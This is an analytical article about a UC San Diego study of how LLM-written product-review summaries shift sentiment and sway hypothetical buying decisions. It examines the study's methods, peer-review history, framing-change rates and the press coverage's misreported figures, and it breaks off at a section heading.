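# The UC San Diego study of chatbot review summaries and buying decisions

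## The study and how it came about

On 9 February 2026 the University of California San Diego announced that customers are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The claim opens *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a press release about a paper that six of the university's researchers had presented at a conference in December 2025. The researchers had large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, summarize product reviews, and they counted how often the tone changed. Then they picked examples in which the tone had changed sharply and gave 70 people either the original reviews or the summaries. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals.

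The researchers believe theirs is the first study to show that biases LLMs introduce into a text affect people's decisions, and the first to measure the effect. "We did not expect how big the impact of the summaries would be," the first author, Abeer Alessa, said in the release. The products were things like headsets, headlamps and radios, so participants had little at stake. Alessa is more worried about other uses of the same technology. In an interview for Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, she named summaries of healthcare documents and of students' profiles in school admissions.

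### Review summaries and the shops that use them

An LLM is a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can produce fluent text. To get a review summary, someone gives the LLM one or more customer reviews and a written instruction (a prompt) to condense them, and it returns a few sentences. Asking for a fair summary does not guarantee one. A summary leaves out most of its source, so a review that mixes praise with complaint can sound quite different depending on which parts the summary keeps.

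Shops want these summaries because shoppers won't read more than a fraction of the reviews on their sites. Amazon introduced its version in August 2023, at first for some mobile shoppers in the United States, and reported that 125 million customers had contributed nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in the previous year. *RevieWeaver* (Adhikary, Alqudah and Udayashankar, 2025), which describes a summarizing system with roots at the electronics chain Best Buy, also starts from the volume of reviews that a consumer has to sift through.

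Amazon calls its summaries "review highlights" and places them directly above the reviews on a product's page. As of late November 2026, it still describes them to customers as a short AI-written paragraph on the features and opinions that come up often in the written reviews. Shoppers can tap on an aspect of the product, such as its speed, to see how many times customers mentioned it, whether they were pleased, and what some of them wrote. Amazon reported on a web page that the highlights were shown to shoppers hundreds of millions of times a week. That figure seems to date from November 2025, judging by a report on the trade site PPC Land. By May 2026, Amazon was also rolling out AI overviews on product pages to all its US shoppers.

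Apple has described how such a system works in more detail than most companies. Its App Store has shown review summaries since the iOS 18.4 update in spring 2025, and Apple says several LLMs work in sequence to produce each one. After a filter removes spam, profanity and fraud, the first model splits each review into statements that each cover one topic and express one sentiment. A second model labels each statement's topic so that the system can group similar ones. The system then selects popular topics and statements that fit the app's overall rating, and a third model turns the selection into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters. During development, Apple had human raters check thousands of sample summaries for faithfulness to the reviews, among other criteria.

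The San Diego researchers gave a model one review and asked for a summary. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, includes an example. In about 220 words, a customer describes a Samsung tablet as fun, light and useful for the price, with good apps, and says it can be very fast. The customer also complains that 8 GB of storage is too little, the extra storage works badly and the battery drains, and in the last paragraph is sending the tablet back. GPT-3.5-turbo reduced this to 45 words in the customer's voice, with half a sentence of praise followed by the complaints. A second model, used as a judge, classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, though the summary is arguably closer to the customer's final verdict than the "neutral" label was. The summary in this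 example sounds more negative than the review, which is the opposite of the shift that made the headlines.

It is unclear how summarizing many reviews instead of one affects the problem. In a summary of five hundred reviews, a caveat dropped from one may well survive through the others, and a rule like Apple's, which ties the selected statements to the overall rating, should limit some drift in tone. But Apple's procedure starts by reducing individual reviews to short statements, so a slant introduced at that stage would carry into every later one. Amazon also shows the reviews directly beneath the summary, where shoppers can check them. The study's measurements apply most directly to a person who pastes one long review into a chatbot, and are indirect evidence about the summary at the top of a product page.

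### The researchers, the models and the three parts of the work

Alessa did the work as a master's student in computer science. She wrote the final paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), with Param Somane, Akshaya Thenkarai Lakshminarasimhan, Julian Skirzynski, Jessica Maria Echterhoff and, as senior author, the computer science professor Julian McAuley. Echterhoff, Alessa, McAuley and two others had published a paper in 2024 on whether LLMs themselves make the decision-making errors that psychologists find in people. The new study tested whether a model's handling of a text could produce such errors in the person reading the result, which the title calls "cognitive bias induction". Its texts came from a public collection of Amazon reviews that McAuley had helped to compile.

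The final version covers six models. UC San Diego lists three small ones whose weights anyone can download (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B), the medium-sized Llama-3-8B, the larger Gemma-3-27B from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, available only through the company's service. The number before "B" in a name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they wanted popular models of varying sizes, open and closed, so that the findings would not depend on a single design. That aim is reasonable, but all six were small or dated compared with the models behind the leading chatbots of 2025, and the gap has widened since.

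The researchers measured three things, and press coverage has sometimes run them together.

The measurement behind the shopping result concerns framing. Framing bias occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1981. To look for changes in framing that could cause this bias, Alessa and colleagues had the models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing change when the two labels differed.

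They used the same summaries to study emphasis. If a review begins with praise and ends with criticism, a summary that draws mostly on the opening will mislead even if every word is accurate. The researchers cut each source into three equal parts and calculated how closely the summary resembled each one. They recorded primacy bias when the summary resembled the first part clearly more than the middle one.

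In the news fact-checking part of the study, the models judged whether news items were true. Some items concerned events later than anything in the models' training data, and each true item had a negated version that a model should reject. The much-quoted 60% "hallucination" figure comes from this part, which involved no summaries or products. Live Science mistakenly reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time "when queried about the products", but the models were answering questions about political news.

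Alongside the measurements the researchers tried 18 ways of correcting the models, with mixed results.

### From preprint to proceedings

Alessa and colleagues added the experiment with human readers, now the best-known part of the paper, after posting the first version as a preprint on 3 July 2025, before any journal or conference had accepted it. The title referred to how much LLM-generated content "induces cognitive bias in users", but the first version involved no users, so it did not test whether changes in a text change people's decisions. Citing earlier psychology research, they wrote that they "assume that a change in framing impacts the user", and in the limitations section they said they still aimed to run a dedicated user study.

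On 28 July Alessa and colleagues submitted the paper, under its present title, to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field. The service separates reviewing from acceptance, which most conferences combine. Reviewers and the area chair who oversees them first assess a paper. Its authors can then take the reviews to a conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept it. The service does not normally make reviews public, but a copy of this exchange is on the website of the university's computer science department. It shows that the July submission was a second attempt. Alessa and colleagues asked for new reviewers, complaining that an earlier one had given the paper an overall mark of one without any specific technical criticism. On the submission form they answered "No" to the question about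 human subjects.

Three new reviewers responded at the end of August. One would have accepted the paper for a main conference, another placed it a level lower, and the third, rs8Y, wanted the authors to revise and resubmit it. rs8Y said the "biggest problem" was that they had never tested whether the altered texts affect human decisions. Without such a test, the paper could show that summaries differ in tone from their sources, which a sceptic might attribute to ordinary summarizing, but not whether the difference harmed readers.

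The authors replied on 15 September, nineteen days after that review, with a new section and the results of a purchase experiment. They gave no dates for the experiment, but they had already announced a study of this kind in the July preprint, so they may have begun it before the review reached them. They also stated in the reply that the experiment used summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review positive, a detail missing from the university's headline claim. The experiment therefore tested the effect of summaries that err in this direction, not the effect of the average summary on the average shopper.

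A week later the area chair recommended the paper for "Findings", a companion series in which ACL conferences publish sound work not accepted for the main program. ACL's *FAQ for the Decision Process, Camera-ready Version, and Findings*, written for the society's 2021 conference, set a target of accepting 21–24% of submissions for the main program and around 15% more for Findings. The area chair thought the study was worthwhile and solid but built on some limiting assumptions. The chair called the new experiment a "pilot study" and discounted rs8Y's concerns on the understanding that the final version would deal with them.

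The program chairs, who made the final decision, judged the paper more favorably. It appeared in December 2025 as a long paper in the main proceedings of IJCNLP-AACL, a joint Asian and international conference in Mumbai. Alessa and colleagues had posted the matching version of the preprint on 30 November.

This history affects how much weight the peer review can carry. The reviewers wrote their reports on a version of the paper without the purchase experiment, then received a single paragraph outlining its design and main results. They asked detailed questions about the thresholds, labels and statistical tests for the framing and primacy measures. None of them commented on the purchase experiment, at least at this stage, though the university put it in its first sentence.

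The reviews changed the paper in another way. The reviewer who liked it best had asked why it left out the Gemma and Qwen models, and the authors added one of each. That is why figures from different versions do not match:

| Version | Models | Framing changes | Primacy bias | Hallucination on recent news | Purchase experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 3 July 2025 | 4 | 21.86% | 5.94% | 57.33% | No |
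| Submission for review, 28 July 2025 | 4 | 21.86% | 5.94% | 60.33% | No |
| Final version, 30 November 2025 | 6 | 26.42% | 10.12% | 60.33% | Yes |

The rise in the framing and primacy columns comes entirely from the two added models, not from a new measurement of the original four. Averaging over all six models and both kinds of text, using the preprint's results for the original four and those that Alessa and colleagues reported for Qwen and Gemma in September, gives exactly the published figures of 26.42% for framing and 10.12% for primacy. The two newer models altered the tone of interviews far more often than the original four had, and the tone of reviews more often than all of them except Phi-3-mini.

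## How often summaries change a review's sentiment, and in which direction

The final paper's figure of 26.42% is a framing-change rate, the share of all summaries that show a framing change. With the symbols that Alessa and colleagues use for the classes, it comes to

$$\varphi_{\text{frame}} = \frac{\text{number of summaries with } f_s \neq f_c}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of summaries, $f_s$ is the class of a summary, and $f_c$ is the class of its source. If 145 of 1,000 summaries end up in a different class from their sources, the rate is 14.5%. A summary that turns a negative review positive adds exactly as much to the total as one that turns a positive review neutral, so the rate carries no information about the size or direction of the changes.

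### How the researchers counted

Each model wrote its summaries at settings that remove nearly all randomness, so a second run should give much the same text. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary separately. Alessa and colleagues disclosed the labelling prompt after a reviewer complained that it was missing. They had asked the model to "classify the framing of this text (Positive, Negative, Neutral)" and to answer with the label only. They did not define the three classes or explain how to label a text that mixes praise and complaint.

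The researchers gave two different accounts of how they chose the reviews. In the preprint, they describe 1,000 random reviews from Amazon's electronics category, none longer than 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs process text), so that each would fit into every model's input. In September 2025, they told the reviewer that they had taken the 1,000 longest reviews under that cap, because earlier work had found that models favor the opening of a text more strongly when the text is long. They gave an average length of 2,180 for the reviews and 1,166 for the interviews, without saying whether they were counting words or tokens. Either way, 2,180 is extremely long for a product review.

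These accounts conflict, and the paper's own example doesn't show which is correct. The shortest review in the September statistics has a length of 790, but the Samsung tablet review in the preprint is only 220 words long, so it could belong to a random sample but not to the set in those statistics. The researchers also don't seem to have switched samples between versions, since the published average still matches the preprint's rates for the original four models.

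The choice determines which reviews the rate describes. A random sample would support an estimate for electronics reviews in general, most of which are short. The longest reviews come from unusually thorough customers, who probably find more to say both for and against a product, and a summary has to leave out far more of what they wrote. Summaries of these reviews probably change the framing more often, so if the September account is right, the rates below may well be too high for ordinary reviews.

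### The rates for the six models

The preprint has the rates for the first four models, and Alessa and colleagues reported those for Qwen and Gemma in their reply to the reviewers:

| Model | Amazon reviews | NPR and CNN interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
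| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% |

The twelve rates add up to 317.0%, for an average of 26.42%. Because each rate comes from 1,000 texts, this average is also the overall share of summaries that changed the sentiment, 3,170 out of 12,000.

On average, the summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 22.4% of cases. UC San Diego wrongly gave the figure as 26.5% in its press release, and Live Science repeated it for "real user reviews". The average of 26.42% includes interviews, which raise it by four points, and it rounds to 26.4%, not 26.5%. Gemma's rate for reviews is exactly 26.5%, though that may be a coincidence.

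Even the corrected average depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Adding Qwen and Gemma raised the average from 20.0% to 22.4% for reviews and from 23.8% to 30.5% for interviews. With 1,000 reviews per model, a rate of about 15% has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, so the order of the two Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo is uncertain. The other three models have clearly higher rates.

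Model size doesn't explain the differences. Llama-3.2-3B is among the smallest of the six models and has one of the lowest rates of changing a review's sentiment class, while the much larger Gemma did so nearly twice as often. The wording of the request may matter. When the researchers used more careful prompts with Llama-3.2-3B, its rate for reviews rose from 14.9% to 23–24%, although the same prompts barely affected Llama-3-8B. The preprint's list of summarizing prompts omits the plain one used for the main results, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap between models comes from the models themselves.

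### Most changes ran toward neutral

In the preprint, Alessa and colleagues also broke the changes down by direction. These are the results for reviews, as percentages of all the summaries that each model wrote:

| Change in class | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 21.2 | 10.4 |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
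| Neutral to positive | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Negative to positive | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Positive to negative | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All changes | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 |

The most common change for every model was from positive to neutral, which made up half of all changes on average. The researchers wrote that the models "tend to downplay positive sentiment in product reviews". Seven months later, UC San Diego announced that LLMs introduce "a positive framing" in summaries. Shifts to positive, from either neutral or negative, accounted for only 3.7% to 4.0% of all review summaries, or about one change in five.

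The university's wording fits the summaries picked for the purchase experiment, but it is misleading about what these four models usually did to a review.

The phrase "downplay positive sentiment" also needs some qualification. Amazon customers mostly leave high ratings, so even a model that treated praise and criticism alike would change more reviews from positive to neutral than from negative to neutral. Total shifts toward the negative and positive ends were nearly equal for GPT-3.5-turbo (8.1% against 7.9%) and Llama-3.2-3B (7.3% against 7.6%). Llama-3-8B leaned slightly negative, and only Phi-3-mini leaned strongly negative (23.8% against 10.7%). All four models tended to shift reviews toward neutral, and about three quarters of all changes ended in that class.

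A pull toward the middle makes glowing reviews sound less positive and scathing ones less negative. This may partly explain why *Soft Deception by Design*, a field study of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that summaries inflated sentiment most for low-rated hotels.

The 4% figure is a share of all reviews. Someone considering a bad product needs to know what share of neutral or negative reviews have summaries that sound positive. If 250 of the 1,000 reviews were neutral or negative, for example, 40 shifts to positive would be 4% of all reviews but 16% of those 250.

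The preprint doesn't report how many reviews were in each class, but its table implies that between about 5% and 33% of neutral and negative reviews became positive, provided that all four models summarized the same reviews. Phi-3-mini moved 9.1% of all reviews out of the negative class, and GPT-3.5-turbo moved 3.1% out of the neutral class, so at least 91 reviews were negative and at least 31 were neutral. Forty shifts among those 122 reviews would be about a third. Phi-3-mini also moved 23% of all reviews out of the positive class, so at most 770 were not positive, and forty of 770 is about 5%. The lower end of the range seems unlikely because Amazon reviews tend to be favorable.

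These results cover only the original four models. For Qwen and Gemma, Alessa and colleagues gave the reviewers only total rates, not broken down by direction. Even if all of those two models' changes were shifts to positive, such shifts would occur in less than 12% of review summaries across all six models.

In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, and they went in both directions. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries went from negative to neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% went from neutral to negative. Full reversals between positive and negative were very rare. An interview about a war or a recession may have a grim subject but an even tone, so a labeller without a definition of "negative" could reasonably choose either class. Frequent changes in both directions look more like uncertainty about where neutral ends and negative begins than like a consistent slant.

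### What happened to the tablet review

In one framing change, the Samsung tablet review went from neutral to negative when summarized. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) offers one way to examine this change. Human raters list the separate positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews and check what percentage of each the summary mentions.

The tablet review contains about six points of praise and about six complaints. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary keeps two of the points of praise (customization and apps) and four of the complaints, leaving out those about the manual and the speakers. It also omits that the customer had connection issues only "from time to time" and still enjoyed the tablet most of the time.

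By this count, the summary leans negative. But the customer was returning the tablet and quite possibly gave it one or two stars. If so, "negative" was the right class for the review, and GPT-4o-mini was wrong to call it neutral. The framing-change rate counts the case the same way whether the summary changed the sentiment or the model misclassified the review.

### How far to trust the labels

One of the paper's reviewers, HufX, objected that the method gives each text a single label even though many texts mix positive and negative points. Alessa and colleagues replied that they were targeting broad shifts in sentiment, not nuances, and left a more detailed evaluation to future work. The objection matters most for long reviews, which are often so close to the border between two labels that losing one or two remarks can change the label. A summary that turns an ecstatic review into a mildly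 pleased one, however, keeps the label "positive" and isn't counted as a change. The method can therefore both overcount and undercount changes, and nobody has worked out which error is larger.

*OpinioRAG* (2025), a system for summarizing large numbers of reviews, includes a finer measure that checks sentiment one aspect at a time. If most of the opinionated comments about a product's battery are unfavorable, a favorable statement about the battery counts as an error, whatever the summary's overall tone.

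The main evidence for GPT-4o-mini as a labeller is a test on 500 random Amazon reviews. The researchers had it guess each customer's star rating from the text, then classed one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. GPT-4o-mini's class matched the customer's 92% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo and 89% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

That is a decent result, but for a somewhat different task. In the test the model guessed a rating from one to five, whereas in the study it had to identify the framing of a text. The test included no summaries or interviews. If the September account of the sample is right, the study's reviews were also far longer than typical ones. A single accuracy figure can also make a labeller look better than it is when one class dominates. If 80% of the 500 customers gave four or five stars, a program that always answered "positive"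 would score 80%. The neutral class, where most of the framing changes ended up, is probably the hardest to label correctly, and the researchers didn't report accuracy for it separately.

Labelling errors could account for a large part of the lower rates. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini mislabels 8% of texts and that its errors on a review and on the summary are unrelated. Even if every summary were faithful, exactly one of the two labels would be wrong in 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7% of pairs, and each such pair would count as a framing change. The measured rates for the two Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo are 14.5% to 16.0%. The true effect of errors is probably smaller, because when GPT-4o-mini mislabels a review it will often mislabel the summary in the same way, and because some of the 8% are reviews whose star ratings don't match their text. The rates of 26% and above are harder to attribute to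 labelling errors.

People also find three-way labels difficult. In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, five annotators labelled 801 tweets as supporting public health measures, opposing them or neutral. Their agreement was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two automated classifiers differed most on the neutral label, which one gave to 499 tweets and the other, an LLM, gave to 269. Tweets about health policy differ greatly from product reviews, but the result suggests that replacing GPT-4o-mini with human labellers, as reviewer rs8Y wanted, would not by itself make it clearer which reviews count as neutral.

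rs8Y's concern was that an LLM might share the blind spots of the models it judges, like a writer proofreading their own work. Alessa and colleagues answered that the practice is increasingly common and that they had followed the usual advice to pick a different and more powerful model as the judge. The area chair was satisfied with this in principle. GPT-4o-mini does come from the same company as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the results show no obvious favoritism, since GPT-3.5-turbo's rate is slightly above those of the two Llama models. A shared blind spot would in any case make the judge miss changes, so it would push the rates down. A more worrying possibility is that the judge responds to style. Summaries tend to be flatter and more impersonal than reviews, and a judge might call them neutral for that reason even when they contain the same opinions.

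A comparison with summaries written by people would help with several of these problems, because the same judge would label both and its errors would affect both. rs8Y asked for such a comparison. The researchers conceded that their study can't show whether LLMs are better or worse than people at this, but argued that the relevant question is whether the bias is acceptable in an automated system, since nobody could hire people to summarize at such a scale. That is a fair point about deployment, but it leaves open how much of the 22% comes from LLMs, how much from condensing a long text into a few sentences, and how much from the labelling.

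*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* examined summaries that each covered many movie reviews, gradually removing the positive or the negative reviews from the input and measuring how far the summary's tone moved. It took a large change in the reviews to shift the models' summaries much, while sentiment in the human-written summaries tracked the reviews one for one. The task was different from the one in the UC San Diego study and the models were older, but the result suggests that some of the flattening is specific to machines.

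### Evidence from newer work

The study gives little basis for predicting how often the leading models of late 2026 would change a review's sentiment. It doesn't show a trend toward improvement, since Gemma and Qwen had high rates of such changes.

More recent research has focused on why summaries drift toward neutral. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, studied the stage of training in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people prefer. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, one of the six models in the San Diego study, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and compared summaries from before and after this stage. Sentiment scores varied 30–40% less afterward, as the summaries clustered more closely around neutral. Three human annotators compared 50 pairs and also found the later summaries less expressive, scoring them 2.1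 on average, against 3.4 for the earlier ones. A different method of preference training had a similar but weaker effect.

This fits the San Diego finding that most changes end in the neutral class and offers a possible cause, though the details are less convincing. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of the flattening to a penalty that developers use during training to keep a model close to its earlier version, and in their results a stronger penalty goes with flatter summaries. One would expect the opposite, since the earlier version wrote more expressive summaries and a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to it. The effect also varies greatly with the penalty's strength, from a 12% reduction in variance at the weakest setting to 65% at the strongest. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also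 describes a systematic shift toward neutral and attributes it to the same penalty.

Studies of other writing tasks have found similar shifts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models, including Llama 3.3 and a version of Claude, continue or answer social media posts about climate change. All four toned down negative emotion, often to neutral and sometimes to positive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which heavy use of LLMs led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question. Models have more freedom over tone when continuing a post or helping with an essay than when summarizing a review, so these results are only indirect evidence of how a newer chatbot would summarize a customer's complaint.

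## The purchase experiment and what "32% more likely" means

For the purchase experiment, Alessa and colleagues picked cases in which an LLM had turned a neutral or negative review positive. Such shifts occurred in only about 4% of the preprint's review summaries. UC San Diego calls these "extreme framing changes" and gives negative to positive as an example. A change from neutral to positive is smaller, and it is unclear how many of the examples were of that kind. Live Science reported that the chosen reviews had very positive or very negative conclusions, which can't be right if all the originals were neutral or negative.

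According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the researchers recruited the 70 or so participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Besides headsets, headlamps and radios, the products included water filters, electric kettles and video doorbells. Kettles and water filters would not normally be in Amazon's electronics category, which supplied the 1,000 reviews for the framing measurements, so the researchers probably took some examples from elsewhere.

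Participants read either a customer's original review or an LLM's summary of one, then said whether they would buy the product and how much they would pay. They did not know that the summary had changed the review's tone. The purchases were hypothetical, so participants neither spent money nor received a product.

According to the more exact figures in Live Science, participants chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading summaries and 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews. Alessa and colleagues reported a chi-squared statistic of 78 for this difference, with one degree of freedom. People would pay 4.5% more for the product with the summaries (t = 4.406 in a linear mixed-effects model).

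### What the accounts disagree on

The university's phrase "would buy the products" suggests that participants answered a yes-or-no question. ScienceBlog instead describes a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, one with a positively slanted review summary and the other with a summary that kept the review's original tone. The ScienceBlog writer had probably read the paper's description of the experiment, since the article links to the final paper and includes details missing from the university's release. The researchers' own wording, that participants "chose products" 84% of the time, fits either version.

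The 52% means something different in each version. If the question was yes or no, about half of the participants would have bought a product after reading a lukewarm or bad review of it, which seems like a lot. If they chose between two products, 52% is close to the 50% expected from picking at random. The original reviews would then have left people with no real preference, and the slanted summary would have given them one.

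In a two-way choice, the 84% and the 52% can't both come from the pairs that ScienceBlog describes, because the two products' shares in each pair add up to 100%. The 52% would have to come from other pairs, in which the product appeared with its original review.

A two-way choice is also weak evidence of whether people would buy anything at all. Unless the researchers offered "neither" as an answer, participants who wanted neither kettle still had to pick one. In that case, the experiment would show that a slanted summary can determine which manufacturer gets a sale, and the harm to shoppers would be ending up with a worse kettle rather than buying one they didn't need.

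Accounts also differ on whether each participant saw both kinds of text. UC San Diego contrasts "participants who read the LLM summaries" with those who read the originals, which suggests two groups. TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds* says the 70 people were randomly assigned to read one or the other. ScienceBlog's description fits better with everyone seeing both. For example, half of the participants might get a summary for the headlamp and the original review for the radio, and the other half the reverse.

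With two groups of about 35, a few enthusiastic shoppers in one group could noticeably widen or narrow the gap. If everyone saw both kinds of text, an enthusiastic shopper would raise both percentages and the gap would stay much the same. But people who see long reviews alternate with short summaries may guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly.

Another open question is whether participants could earn a bonus for giving the same answer as the majority. Researchers sometimes offer such a bonus to keep people attentive when a question has no correct answer, but it also gives people a reason to predict others' answers instead of giving their own. Someone who reads a glowing summary but has doubts about the product may still choose it, expecting that most others will. Readers of a review that mixes praise and complaint can't tell as easily what the majority will choose.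 A bonus would therefore tend to raise the 84% figure while leaving the 52% figure near 50%, and the gap would partly reflect guesses about other people.

The university and most of the press report 70 participants, though the figure 72 also appears. The published statistics fit 70 better, as the reconstruction of the choices below shows.

### Percentage points, percentages and odds

The "32%" is the difference between 84% and 52%, which makes it 32 percentage points. With the more exact figures the gap is 31.4 points, so even in the right unit it should round to 31. There are several correct ways to express the result:

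| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 83.7 − 52.3 | 31.4 percentage points |
| Relative increase in choosing the product | 83.7 ÷ 52.3 = 1.60 | 60% more |
| Relative decrease in not choosing it | 16.3 ÷ 47.7 = 0.34 | 66% less |
| Odds ratio | (83.7 ÷ 16.3) ÷ (52.3 ÷ 47.7) | 4.7 |

"32% more likely" normally means a relative increase. A reader who knows the 52.3% figure would therefore expect 69% of choices (1.32 × 52.3%) to favor the product after a summary, but the researchers found 84%. Unusually, the error makes the finding sound weaker than it was. Alessa and colleagues use the same wording in the final paper's abstract, so the error did not start with the press office. ScienceBlog corrected it to "a 32 percentage point gap".

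The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Participants chose the product about 1.1 times for every time they didn't after reading the original reviews, and about 5.1 times after reading the summaries. The odds ratio of 4.7 compares these two odds. It doesn't mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to choose the product, which would be impossible because 52% already chose it after reading the original reviews.

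These measures describe the same result equally well, but they predict very different results in other settings. Suppose 3% of visitors to a product page buy the product. Adding 31 percentage points would give 34%, which is absurd. A relative increase of 60% would give 4.8%, and an odds ratio of 4.7 would give almost 13%. The experiment gives no reason to choose between the last two, or to expect either.

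MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* also distorts the figure, changing it to "84% of the people". The university wrote "in 84% of cases", and a case is one decision about one product. The 84% could come from participants who each accepted most of the products, or from many who accepted everything and a few who refused everything.

The final paper's abstract also omits that the experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned positive, as the researchers told reviewer rs8Y. It refers simply to "a summary of the review generated by an LLM". If 4% of summaries shift to positive and each of those raises purchases by 31 points, the average effect over all summaries is just over 1 point. This estimate excludes summaries that make a good review sound worse, which could cancel the effect.

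In the same reply, Alessa and colleagues presented the framing-change rate as showing how often alterations occur ("21%") and the experiment as showing whether they can affect decisions ("yes, significantly"). But the 21% covers changes in every direction, and the experiment tested only one. The researchers conceded that the dose-response relationship, or how much the effect on readers grows with the size of the change in the text, is still unknown.

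### How many choices there were

A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those one would expect if the type of text made no difference. The statistic depends on the number of choices as well as on the size of the gap, so it is possible to work backward from the published figures. When both conditions have the same number of choices, the basic formula comes to

$$\chi^2 = \frac{N\,(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

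where $N$ is the total number of choices, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares in the two conditions, and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With 0.837 and 0.523, the average is 0.68, and a chi-squared of 78 requires about 690 choices. That is roughly ten for each of 70 people.

Exactly ten each fits even better. Seventy people would then have made 700 choices, 350 in each condition, and only one set of whole numbers matches the published percentages:

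| Text | Chose the product | Did not | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM summary | 293 | 57 | 83.7% |
| Original review | 183 | 167 | 52.3% |

The basic formula gives 79.4 for these counts. Adding a continuity correction gives 78.0, the published figure. Many researchers make this small adjustment for tables with two rows and two columns, and the statistics program R applies it by default. If 72 people had made ten choices each, split evenly, there would be 360 choices per condition, and no whole number out of 360 rounds to 83.7% or 52.3%. Perhaps 72 people signed up and the researchers excluded two. Uneven groups or missing answers could allow other counts, so this reconstruction is likely but not certain.

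The total of 350 choices doesn't show whether there were separate groups, because it could come from 35 people making ten choices each or from 70 people making five in each condition.

### Ten answers from one person

A chi-squared of 78 is far above the thresholds for statistical significance with one degree of freedom, which are 3.84 at the usual 5% level and 10.8 at the 0.1% level. But the test assumes that the 700 choices are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help to predict another. Ten answers from one person are not independent, because some people like gadgets and say yes to nearly everything, while others distrust all advertising. Ten more answers from the same person therefore provide less information than one answer each from ten new people.

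How much this matters depends on the design. With separate groups, statisticians often estimate the loss of information with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would give 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 700 choices would then carry about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the chi-squared would fall from 78 to about 28. The margin of error on the gap would grow from ±6.5 points to about ±11, so the true gap could plausibly be from 20 to 42 points.

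Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, whichever design the researchers used. In the worst case, where every participant gave the same answer all ten times, there would in effect be only 70 observations, but chi-squared would still be about 8, well past the 5% threshold. If each participant saw both kinds of text, their general readiness to buy would affect both conditions alike, and the ordinary test would probably understate the evidence.

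The small number of products raises a similar problem that is harder to dismiss. If all the participants judged the same ten products, the 350 choices after summaries were reactions to only ten summaries, and one unusually flattering summary could contribute up to ten of the 31 points. ScienceBlog reports that the effect appeared in nearly every product category, so it doesn't seem to depend on one or two products. But having 700 more people read the same ten summaries wouldn't show how people respond to other summaries.

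For prices, the researchers used a method that can deal with repeated answers. A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the summaries while allowing for differences between people, between products, or both. One common form is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the price that person $i$ would pay for product $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the person read a summary and 0 if they read the original. $u_i$ is how far the person's prices tend to be above or below the average, $v_j$ is the same for the product, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. A generous participant has a high $u_i$, which keeps their generosity from being counted as an effect of the summary, $\beta_1$. A version of this method for yes-or-no answers and two-way choices would have suited the purchase decisions better than the chi-squared test that the researchers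 reported to the reviewers.

### A 4.5% higher price

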